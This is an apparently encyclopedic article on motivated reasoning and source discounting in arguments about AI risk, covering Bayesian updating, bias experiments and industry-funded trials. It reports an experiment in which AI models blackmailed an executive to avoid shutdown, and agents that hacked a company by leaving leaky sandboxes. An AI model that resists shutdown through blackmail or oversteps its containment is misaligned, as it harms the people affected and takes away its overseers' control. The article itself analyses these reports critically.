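# Motivated reasoning and source-based dismissal among AI boosters and AI skeptics

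## Boosters, skeptics and how beliefs respond to evidence

Motivated reasoning occurs when people's reasoning is shaped by a wish to reach a certain conclusion, and not only by a wish to be accurate. Source-based dismissal is rejecting a finding because of who produced, funded or reported it. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) gives people many occasions for both. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported an experiment in which most of 16 leading AI models at least sometimes blackmailed a fictional company executive who was about to shut them down. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, cited the result to Blaze Media as evidence that people may be unable to control AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the same study irresponsible in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over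 blackmail scenarios* and said its makers wanted a headline.

### Two questions behind the labels

Harris and Sacks don't fit at opposite ends of a scale from believers in AI to doubters, because Sacks doesn't doubt AI in general. He went on the same program to talk about its benefits for workers. Such a scale also combines the question of how capable AI is or soon will be with the question of how dangerous it is. A very capable system might be safe, and a mediocre one can do harm if a hospital relies on it.

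A booster expects AI to be very capable soon and mostly beneficial. A safety advocate also expects it to be very capable, and therefore dangerous. A skeptic thinks other people exaggerate AI's abilities, its dangers, or both, so the word "skeptic" means little unless the writer specifies which.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is a clear example of a booster. In a July 2026 op-ed, he assumed that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will exist and asked who will have access to it (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). Boosters can still see risks. Two weeks later, and days after a Meta model had hacked another company, Zuckerberg published a much longer essay that put concentration first among the risks (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

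Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, thinks AI is capable and dangerous. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in equity, because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives. Safety advocates differ a good deal on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, puts the chance at about 80%, while Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, puts it at 10% to 50%.

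Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is probably the best-known proponent of the view that AI is overrated and harmful in ordinary ways. In November 2026 she asked regulators to pay attention to the harm AI is already doing to labor, education, healthcare and the environment (KIRO 7, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). She criticizes both boosters and "doomers". In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) argue that the two groups are alike because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful.

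It is harder to find anyone who thinks AI is both overrated and harmless. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, comes closest. In May 2026, he described AI tools as powerful but still not very good at reasoning, and he expected no human-level AI for quite a while (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). In October he said that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). But he fits the description only loosely. Like a booster, he thinks AI agents will help everyone with their jobs, and he thinks talk of extinction does real damage, particularly to teenagers who believe it. He also has a stake in the matter, since he chairs his own company, AMI Labs, which is building systems meant to overcome the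 limits he sees in today's models.

Many people fit none of these positions. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, Ramez Naam calls himself an AI optimist but doubts the most radical forecasts, both utopian and dystopian. The psychologist Gary Marcus expects powerful AI eventually but doubts that the current kind of model will lead to it, and he still wants a dedicated regulator.

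The meaning of "skeptic" has changed over time. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a safety advocate, used it for people who doubted that AI was dangerous. His survey treats their disagreement partly as a problem to be explained and corrected. It compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, lists conflicts of interest and cognitive biases among the reasons for it, and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton applied the word to people who doubted what AI could do. His Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divided AI's critics into a camp that thinks AI "is fake and sucks" and a camp, his own, that thinks it is real and dangerous.

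Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and calls himself an AI skeptic, answered within days. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, described eight groups of skeptics, from cognitive scientists to critics of AI art, and gave Marcus a ninth entry to himself. For each group, he asked whether its members believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. His answer was no for seven and "kind of" for one, a group of journalists and bloggers he calls neo-Luddites. Riley acknowledges that his list is one insider's impression, but it shows how much Newton's two camps leave out. He also puts Bender in a group that sees AI's power as significant and dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the fourfold map's description of her as someone who finds it overrated. Bender herself would reject the question. Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, objects to any framing on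 which the debate is about whether AI is "a thing", and wants to talk about the industry's economics and about rules for data and labor.

### Dismissal from opposite directions

The map is crude, but unlike a single line from believers to doubters, it explains why two groups that agree on almost nothing else both have a reason to dismiss a safety finding. Such a finding, for example a report that a model blackmailed someone in a test, usually implies that the system was able to do it and that this is a reason to worry. Boosters can accept the ability and resist the worry. Skeptics of AI's abilities resist the first implication, because they don't believe there is a capable agent to worry about.

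They accordingly differ on where such findings come from. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit a company that is subject to it. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A month later the writer Richard Seymour made a different accusation from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn of extinction are telling investors how important their work is in order to attract money, and that the fantasy distracts from damage AI is already doing.

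LeCun doesn't fully agree with either of them. In May he advised people to ignore AI chief executives because they have a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. In October he called the same executives' talk of extinction the worst marketing campaign imaginable, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". These remarks can be reconciled, since boasting about a product's power may help sell it, while talk of extinction does not. Still, if LeCun is right about the marketing, Seymour is wrong about it. Calling Amodei "deluded" also differs from calling him dishonest, because it implies that he believes what he says.

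Alexander answers the suspicion of bad faith by pointing out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. This is strong evidence against the idea that he made up the worry to sell a product, but it has no bearing on LeCun's charge or on whether a particular experiment was any good.

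Political allegiance doesn't predict who will dismiss what, either. The day after publishing Seymour's essay, Jacobin ran a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips disagreed with the many people on the left who call warnings about AI risk "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so benefits the companies. That same week, in another magazine of the American left, Futrelle argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) that the year's reports of destructive AI behavior justified fear and aggressive regulation.

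### How far a finding should move a belief

None of these people has to believe every alarming study. Probability theory has a standard way to work out how much a given study should change someone's mind, using two numbers. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

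Bayes' rule combines them, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI model deceives its users in everyday work. Testers then catch the model in a lie. The reader thinks a deceptive model would fail this test 60% of the time, and an honest one would fail it 20% of the time, perhaps because the test is confusing. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the reader's odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

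Counting gives the same answer. Among 100 such models, 10 are deceptive, and 6 of those fail the test. Of the 90 honest models, 18 also fail. Deceptive models therefore account for 6 of the 24 failures, or a quarter.

So this reader can take the test seriously, more than double the probability they give the claim, and still think it is probably false. Someone who started at 1% would end up near 3%. An impatient observer might think both were refusing to listen. More evidence should persuade them, because the ratios multiply. A second independent test with the same result takes the first reader from 25% to 50%, and a third takes them to 75%. Ten news stories about one experiment count only once, because they all report the same evidence.

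Most of the real argument is about the likelihood ratio, especially how likely the result would be if the claim were false. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing what people had asked and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. In terms of Bayes' rule, he was saying that bad sandboxes lead to break-outs whether or not AI is dangerous in the way safety advocates fear, so the break-out is weak evidence either way. A safety advocate could answer that an agent that leaves its sandbox whenever it can is just what advocates warned about. This disagreement is about evidence, and examining the sandbox and the agents' instructions could help resolve it.

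In the same interview LeCun said that many people who work on AI safety have an agenda to push. Looking into that does not help settle the question of the break-out. A reader who stops there has committed *prior-driven dismissal*, which means rejecting a finding because it is improbable on one's existing beliefs, including beliefs about its source, without examining the method. Bayes' rule allows a low prior, and the identity of a source can properly affect the likelihood ratio, since some sources would report an alarming result whatever happened. The mistake is to set the ratio at 1, the value at which evidence changes nothing, without examining the method. The resulting error grows over time, and a reader who treats all three of the tests above this way is still at 10% after the third, when Bayes' rule gives 75%.

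The opposite mistake tends to begin with a *congenial finding*, one that fits what the reader already believes or wants to be true. A finding can fit a reader's beliefs without being welcome. For example, a safety advocate who reads that a model blackmailed someone may have expected the result and still find it dreadful. In either case, the reader feels little need to check the method and often goes on to *overclaiming*, stating a conclusion stronger or broader than the study supports.

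A likelihood ratio applies to one particular claim, so the same result can be strong evidence for a narrow claim and weak evidence for a broad one. This makes overclaiming easy. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off every harmless way for the models to reach their goals, and they knew of no similar case in real use. Their result strongly supports the claim that safety training did not reliably prevent blackmail under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence that AI will be uncontrollable, because contrived conditions could produce blackmail in a test even if people could control AI in practice. The 96% blackmail rate that Harris quoted was for the two models that did worst.

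People can also overgeneralize from reports of what AI cannot do. Marcus has for years published prompts that OpenAI's models failed, including simple reasoning problems that GPT-3 got wrong. Those failures were good evidence about GPT-3, but they did not show that no model of its kind would ever solve such problems. When someone ran Marcus's prompts through the later GPT-4, it got them all right, according to Platformer. Marcus told Newton that developers often train new models on the examples critics publish, and that the models still miss slight variations. If so, GPT-4 would probably have passed whether or not it could reason, and its success has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Unpublished variations would make a better test.

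## Motivated reasoning and the evidence that both sides do it

People may misjudge a study because they are in a hurry, know too little statistics, or start from a prior that was reasonable but wrong. Such mistakes count as motivated reasoning only if wanting a certain answer contributed to them.

### How a wish changes a judgment

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave psychologists their standard account of how motives affect reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the facts and methods that seem most appropriate. When they have a directional goal, they want a particular answer and tend to use the facts and methods most likely to produce it.

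People with a directional goal usually don't feel that they are cheating. On Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search memory for support. They don't notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that a different goal would have brought other facts to mind. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a term taken from earlier researchers. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may remember more of their past successes than their failures, and may even work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work.

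Readers can shift their standards of proof in the same way. A reader who dislikes a result looks for flaws, and will probably find some because nearly every study has them, while a reader who likes the result stops checking sooner. A booster may stop examining Anthropic's blackmail experiment after noticing the contrived set-up, and a safety advocate after seeing how many models misbehaved, so both can end up with a lopsided view without saying anything false.

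Motivated reasoning has limits. In an experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, people read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease progress faster, which was unwelcome to heavy coffee drinkers. Others read that caffeine slowed it down, which was unwelcome to people who consumed little caffeine. Readers who had reason to dislike the result were less persuaded and listed fewer strengths when asked about the method, but they still recognized which parts of the method were stronger than others.

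An earlier experiment tried to separate wishes from beliefs. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women also appeared only when the article described the risks as serious. This is better evidence of a motive than most experiments provide, because the pattern is hard to explain by prior beliefs alone.

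### The death penalty experiment

The most famous experiment in this field is in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firmly in favor of the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain how students rated the studies.

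The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively on average, but gave the study that found deterrence a lower score (−2.1) than the other (−0.3). After reading both studies, supporters reported being more in favor of the death penalty than before, and opponents reported being more against it. Lord and colleagues called this attitude polarization.

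Later researchers have mostly confirmed the biased ratings. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman (2009) asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading the report. Those who predicted correctly rated the study's method more highly. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues.

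The polarization finding has held up much less well. Lord and colleagues asked students to report how their own views had changed, which people may not do accurately. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people only infrequently make a real shift from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, identified a more basic problem, which is that the 1979 experiment had no control group. They repeated it online with 118 people and got much the same ratings, and the same self-reported polarization. But they also randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Comparing these groups, they found that people moved toward whatever the evidence supported, whether they had started out for the death penalty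 or against it. Two further experiments on other samples turned up no backlash either. (*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the published article, none of which affects this conclusion.)

People can therefore criticize a study harshly and still be influenced by it. If the same holds for AI, a booster who calls a safety experiment badly designed may still come away slightly more worried.

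### Parapsychologists and their critics

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested whether scientific training reduces motivated reasoning among people who disagreed about extrasensory perception (ESP). According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler mailed an invented study to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics of ESP, using addresses from the two sides' own organizations. The study was a ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to send an image telepathically to another who is in mild sensory isolation. Versions of the study differed in the quality of the method and in whether they reported telepathy.

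Roughly 74 parapsychologists and 39 skeptics replied, or about 38% and 30% of each group. Both groups rated a study higher when it agreed with them. The effect was somewhat larger among the skeptics, but the difference could easily be chance (p < 0.10). The written comments favor the skeptics, who criticized the good method less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticized both equally. Overall, neither group was clearly more objective.

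The skeptics did have an excuse, since telepathy would be an astonishing discovery and a low prior can make it reasonable to suspect an error in any study that reports it. Still, these scientists were judging features such as randomization and blinding, and in both groups the ratings depended on the result. Dan Kahan, a law professor, studies how people assess evidence about disputed risks. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, he says that motives can steer slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to this.

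### Are left and right equally biased?

The largest body of evidence comes from American politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, which had 18,815 participants in total. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives evaluated nearly identical information that either suited their politics or didn't. In some experiments, researchers changed a study's result, as Lord and colleagues had. In others, they changed the apparent source, for example by presenting the same welfare policy as a Democratic or a Republican proposal.

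Ditto and colleagues expressed the bias as a correlation, where 0 means that people judged congenial and uncongenial information alike. The average was 0.245, a small to medium effect. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. The overall figure may be too high, because published studies averaged 0.266 and unpublished ones 0.139, but the comparison between the two sides did not depend on whether the studies were published.

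Individual studies vary widely around these averages. In a 2017 gun control experiment by Kahan and colleagues, conservatives showed a bias of 0.352 and liberals only 0.072. In another gun control experiment, by MacCoun and Paletz in 2009, liberals showed a bias of 0.270, while conservatives rated the uncongenial result more highly (−0.248). Ditto and colleagues estimate that in any single study the true difference could favor either side by about 0.175. They looked for an explanation, such as the topic or the type of participants, but didn't find one.

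Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that similar averages do not prove that the two sides are equally biased. Most of the original researchers had not set out to compare liberals with conservatives, and Baron and Jost argued that these researchers had chosen issues and materials in ways that systematically avoided differences between the two. An average over such issues would show similar bias on both sides even if one side were more biased about politics in general. Baron and Jost also argued that the results could reflect people with different prior beliefs updating without bias.

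Ditto and seven coauthors replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that a fair comparison needs topics on which both sides have strong, opposed preferences, and that such topics don't guarantee equal bias. For example, Democrats might have judged a policy by its content while Republicans went by the party label. They also thought it just as plausible that researchers, who are mostly liberal, would drift toward topics that make liberals look good. Both suggestions about the researchers are guesses, as Ditto and his coauthors admitted. They doubted that anyone could draw up a representative sample of all political issues, and said that the results did not settle the wider debate.

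It seems that liberals and conservatives are both biased, and that nobody has shown them to be equally biased in general. Even if Baron and Jost are right to object to the choice of topics, the studies still measured a bias of 0.235 among liberals. Whatever symmetry exists between liberals and conservatives can't be carried over to AI, because boosters, skeptics and safety advocates don't line up with left and right. One of these groups might well be more biased than the others.

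### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

In a 2017 experiment, Kahan and his colleagues showed people a table of invented results in which the larger number suggested the wrong answer, so people had to compare proportions to get it right. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream, but when it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, their skill helped mainly if the right answer suited their politics. The most numerate people were therefore the most divided over the handgun table. Kahan and his colleagues called this *motivated numeracy* and proposed that people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when the first impression is unwelcome.

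The idea that numerate people are more prone to motivated reasoning has not held up well, though it is an appealing explanation of why clever people disagree about AI. Persson and colleagues did not reproduce the larger bias among numerate people in a 2021 replication that was preregistered, meaning that they committed to a plan before collecting data. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. These results leave little reason to think that numerical skill makes the bias worse, but they don't show that it protects people from bias.

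### Two experiments on AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used the same kind of table to test judgments of AI. They ran two preregistered experiments with German adults. In the first, 1,692 people read about satisfaction with the processing of parking permits. One version of the table looked like this:

| Applications processed by | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
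|---|---:|---:|
| Specialized clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 |

The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%. A second group saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so the clerks did better. Two more groups saw the numbers labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which gave participants no reason to favor either. All participants had already filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI.

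Attitudes to AI made a difference to who got the answer right only when people saw the AI labels. Among them, those whose attitudes strongly favored the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw the neutral labels, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely to.

The second experiment had 2,464 participants and covered two topics. Attitudes had a similarly strong effect when the topic was the safety of self-driving cars. When the topic was predicting whether prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome results made people less accurate, but welcome ones did not make them significantly more accurate. Hemesath and Tepe dropped a fourth topic, AI that detects tumors, because they had accidentally reversed values and labels in two of the tables.

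This is direct evidence that attitudes to AI distort how people read results about AI, and the neutral tables make it hard to blame poor arithmetic alone. How attitudes do so is less clear. In the parking permit experiment, participants chose the correct one of two possible answers just 52% of the time, so many of them were probably guessing based on their attitudes. That differs from understanding a study and then explaining it away, which is what people in the AI debate accuse each other of. Hemesath and Tepe note that giving less weight to a surprising table would be less irrational if participants took it as a signal and not as an objective evaluation.

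The experiments also don't compare enthusiasts with critics. The main analysis measures how well a person's attitude fits the correct answer, so it groups enthusiasts reading good news about AI with critics reading bad news and can't show which side is more biased. The participants were members of the German public, few of whom can have had a career or reputation that depended on the answer.

### What might motivate each camp

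A person's attitude toward AI does not establish their motive. Someone who dislikes AI because they are afraid of losing their job would score similarly on the questionnaire to someone who dislikes it because they have often seen it make mistakes. Commentators have proposed several more specific motives, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Money is the obvious motive, and Sacks, Seymour and LeCun all allege it. People who warn of danger do have financial interests, but so do Zuckerberg and LeCun, who have AI companies of their own. Testing whether a financial stake changes how people read evidence would require giving the same study to people with and without one. The German experiments did not do this. Research on funding effects doesn't answer the question either, since it covers what sponsored researchers publish, not how readers with a stake judge other people's work.

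Careers may also give people on both sides a motive to defend their views. A safety researcher would lose a good deal if AI turned out to be harmless, as would a critic who had spent years arguing that language models cannot reason if it turned out that they can. A booster may have left a secure job for an AI company. Koehler's parapsychologists were in a similar position, but his experiment can't separate their professional interest from their sincere belief in ESP. For AI, this motive remains conjecture, and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a counterexample.

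Identity has better support as an explanation for bias in politics. Geoffrey Cohen's welfare policy experiment, which varied only which party backed the policy, produced the largest bias (0.696) of the 51 experiments that Ditto and colleagues examined. It is less clear whether being an AI booster or skeptic works like belonging to a party. Some people openly call themselves one or the other, as Riley does. But Hemesath and Tepe found that the effect of attitudes to AI was about the same across the political spectrum, so ordinary political identity doesn't seem to explain that effect.

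Fear is harder to assess because it could work in either direction. Kunda's coffee drinkers doubted a frightening result, presumably because they wanted it to be false. By that logic, a safety advocate who dreads human extinction has a motive to *reject* evidence of danger. But fear could also make people see threats everywhere. Because it could explain both accepting and rejecting the evidence, fear explains very little until someone measures it. The German questionnaire included questions about whether people found AI sinister or felt uncomfortable about it, but it combined the answers with beliefs about errors and unethical use.

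People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay called this *solution aversion* in 2014, after finding that Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of global warming when the proposed solution relied on the free market than when it relied on government regulation. Similarly, boosters may doubt that AI is dangerous because they don't want it regulated, and left-wing skeptics may doubt it because they don't want AI companies to be treated as guardians of humanity. Safety advocates who already favor strict rules would be tempted to believe that AI is dangerous.

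The German experiments provide a partial test, since Hemesath and Tepe also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. Views on regulation hardly mattered on parking permits, and they advise caution about a mild effect on self-driving cars. On reoffending, people whose views on regulation conflicted with the correct answer were up to 15 points less likely to choose it. This is suggestive, but it rests on a single question because the four they had planned to combine didn't correlate well. Unlike Campbell and Kay, they also didn't vary the remedy.

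People may also reject a finding because it offends them morally. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) had 101 people rate how well invented studies had been conducted. Reports with offensive conclusions scored 3.36 on a five-point scale, against 3.76 for neutral ones. In a second experiment, paying people to be accurate did not reduce the difference. Colombo and colleagues had tried to match the claims for credibility beforehand, but the match was loose. One neutral claim, that eating breakfast is associated with a healthy weight, was far more believable than the offensive ones.

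Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025), in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, gave people abstracts that were identical except for the conclusion, such as whether liberals or conservatives were more open-minded. Across five experiments with 7,040 participants, offended readers were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible or to deny that data could answer the question. They also endorsed contradictory complaints, such as that the findings were preposterous and that they were old news. In the first experiment, offense was closely related to denying that the question was researchable, but barely related to finding the abstract confusing.

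None of these abstracts was about AI. Someone who calls a report of AI misbehavior both obvious and impossible would fit the pattern, but two critics who each make one of those complaints would not.

### The bias blind spot

People tend to propose such motives for the other side, as Yampolskiy did for those who doubt AI risk and Seymour for those who warn of it. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this tendency the *bias blind spot*. They found that people considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American.

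Ditto and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party was considerably more biased than their own. If the meta-analysis is right, each was right that the other party was biased but wrong that it was more biased. The researchers suggest in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind* that people may recognize bias in others better than in themselves.

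Kunda's account makes this unsurprising. When people examine their own reasoning, they find the facts they recalled and the flaws they noticed, all of which may be real, but not the facts that never came to mind. When they look at an opponent, they see a conclusion that suits the opponent. So a booster, skeptic, or safety advocate who examines their own reasoning and finds only good arguments has learned very little about whether they are biased.

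Trying harder to be fair may not help much either. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and told some students to be as objective as possible, but the bias remained. They had more success when they told students to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result.

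## Discounting a finding because of its source

*Source discounting* means giving a finding less weight because of its source, without necessarily rejecting it. People often do this for bad reasons, but they can't avoid it altogether. Few readers can rerun an experiment, so most have to rely on someone else's account of it, and some sources are more reliable than others. The best evidence on how much readers discount a source, and how much they should, comes from medicine, where drug companies fund many trials of their own products.

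### How doctors treat drug company trials

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim, a physician and lawyer at Harvard, and eight colleagues published an experiment on whether doctors judge a trial by its method or by who paid for it. According to MDedge, they sent summaries of invented drug trials to about 500 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 responded. Each doctor read three summaries, about new drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina.

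The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what its summary said about funding. Each summary named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), named one of the 12 largest drug companies, or didn't mention funding. Because rigor and funding varied separately, the researchers could tell how much each mattered.

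The doctors did notice quality. They were 36% less likely to say they would prescribe a drug after a low-rigor trial than after a medium-rigor one. But they were also 32% less likely to prescribe it if a company had paid for the trial than if the summary didn't mention funding, so a company's name did almost as much damage as a weaker method. Compared with NIH funding the gap was wider, and American Medical News (2012) puts doctors at only 52% as likely to prescribe after an industry trial. (These percentages compare odds, so the differences in probability were smaller.)

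Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors discounted industry-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were good or bad. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its method and not on its funding (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

The experiment probably doesn't measure distrust cleanly. The industry summaries also disclosed that the lead author had financial ties to the company, according to a summary by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the experiment. The doctors may therefore have been reacting to the author as much as to the funder. They also knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding, so some may have reported the distrust they thought a careful doctor should have.

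Other doctors have shown less of this discounting. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on confidence in a trial's conclusions. In a similar experiment, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists found an invented antipsychotic trial about equally reliable with and without a disclosure of industry funding. They were more critical when the trial reported that the drug worked. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives, or money from a company, found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

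### How much of the distrust companies have earned

Jeffrey Drazen, then the editor of NEJM, sided with the researchers and argued that doctors should judge a study by the quality of the information in its full report. A physician disagreed in NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Companies can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, replace the main outcome with one that looks better, or compare their drug with a weak competitor. The published trial may still be large, randomized and blinded, so a reader who checks only those features will miss these problems.

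This is a good argument for some discount, but it doesn't establish how large the discount should be. The Incidental Economist adds that a few notorious cases don't show that industry research is worse overall.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane systematic review by Lundh and colleagues, provides better evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Yet they did no worse on standard checks for bias and did better on blinding. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that these checks could not explain.

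Even these figures don't directly show how much to discount a company-funded result, because companies may choose to test drugs that they have good reason to think will work, and more of those trials should succeed. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by examining trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials of the same two drugs with other funding.

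Across all the drugs in the data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when it was compared with the same competitors without that sponsorship. Oostrom traced most of the difference to publication bias, because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. Adding unpublished trials to the data reduced the difference. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors gained an advantage through dose, trial length or choice of patients, although they may have made other design choices that the data don't record.

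If publication bias is the main problem, Kesselheim's doctors had a better case than Kesselheim thought. A company can hide a rigorous trial as easily as a sloppy one, so it may be reasonable to discount both by similar amounts. But the discount should depend on other things, such as whether the trial was on a public register from the start, which makes a bad result harder to hide. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect among trials registered this way.

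### Who counts as an expert

A doctor can find out who funded a trial before looking at the result. In public arguments, people often decide how much to trust a source after they see its conclusions.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman demonstrated this in an experiment published in 2011. They showed Americans an invented scientist with impressive credentials and a sample of his writing on global warming. Pacific Standard reports that when the scientist wrote that the risk was high, 87% of people on the left and 23% on the right agreed that he was trustworthy and knowledgeable. When a scientist with the same credentials wrote that the risk was low, 47% on the left and 86% on the right agreed.

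"Left" and "right" are approximations. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers sorted people by cultural outlook and compared "egalitarian communitarians" with "hierarchical individualists". The change was larger among the hierarchical individualists (63 percentage points against about 40), but that doesn't prove they were more biased. They may have started out more certain that the other view was wrong.

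Kahan and his colleagues inferred that people more readily count someone as an expert when that person agrees with their group. Their critics also read them as concluding that telling the public about a scientific consensus will only divide people further. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden (2017) wrote that this prediction had largely failed. He was defending his own research against Kahan's criticism, but his view fits Guess and Coppock's finding that people moved toward unwelcome evidence about the death penalty.

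### How one report changes both belief and trust

Kahan's result looks like motivated reasoning, but someone with no wishes about global warming might show the same pattern. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, most people will conclude that the stranger is unreliable, even if they don't care whether the Earth is round.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann put this idea into a simple model in 2003, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, explain and test. In the model, a source is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source pays no attention to the truth, and says that the claim is true with some fixed probability. Three numbers describe the listener's position:

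- *h* is the probability the listener gives the claim before hearing the report.
- *r* is the probability that the source is reliable.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source would say the claim is true.

If the claim is true, the listener hears the report whenever the source is reliable, and sometimes when it isn't. The probability of the report is then r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would make the report, so the probability is (1 − r)a. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule then gives two results:

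*belief in the claim after the report = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)*

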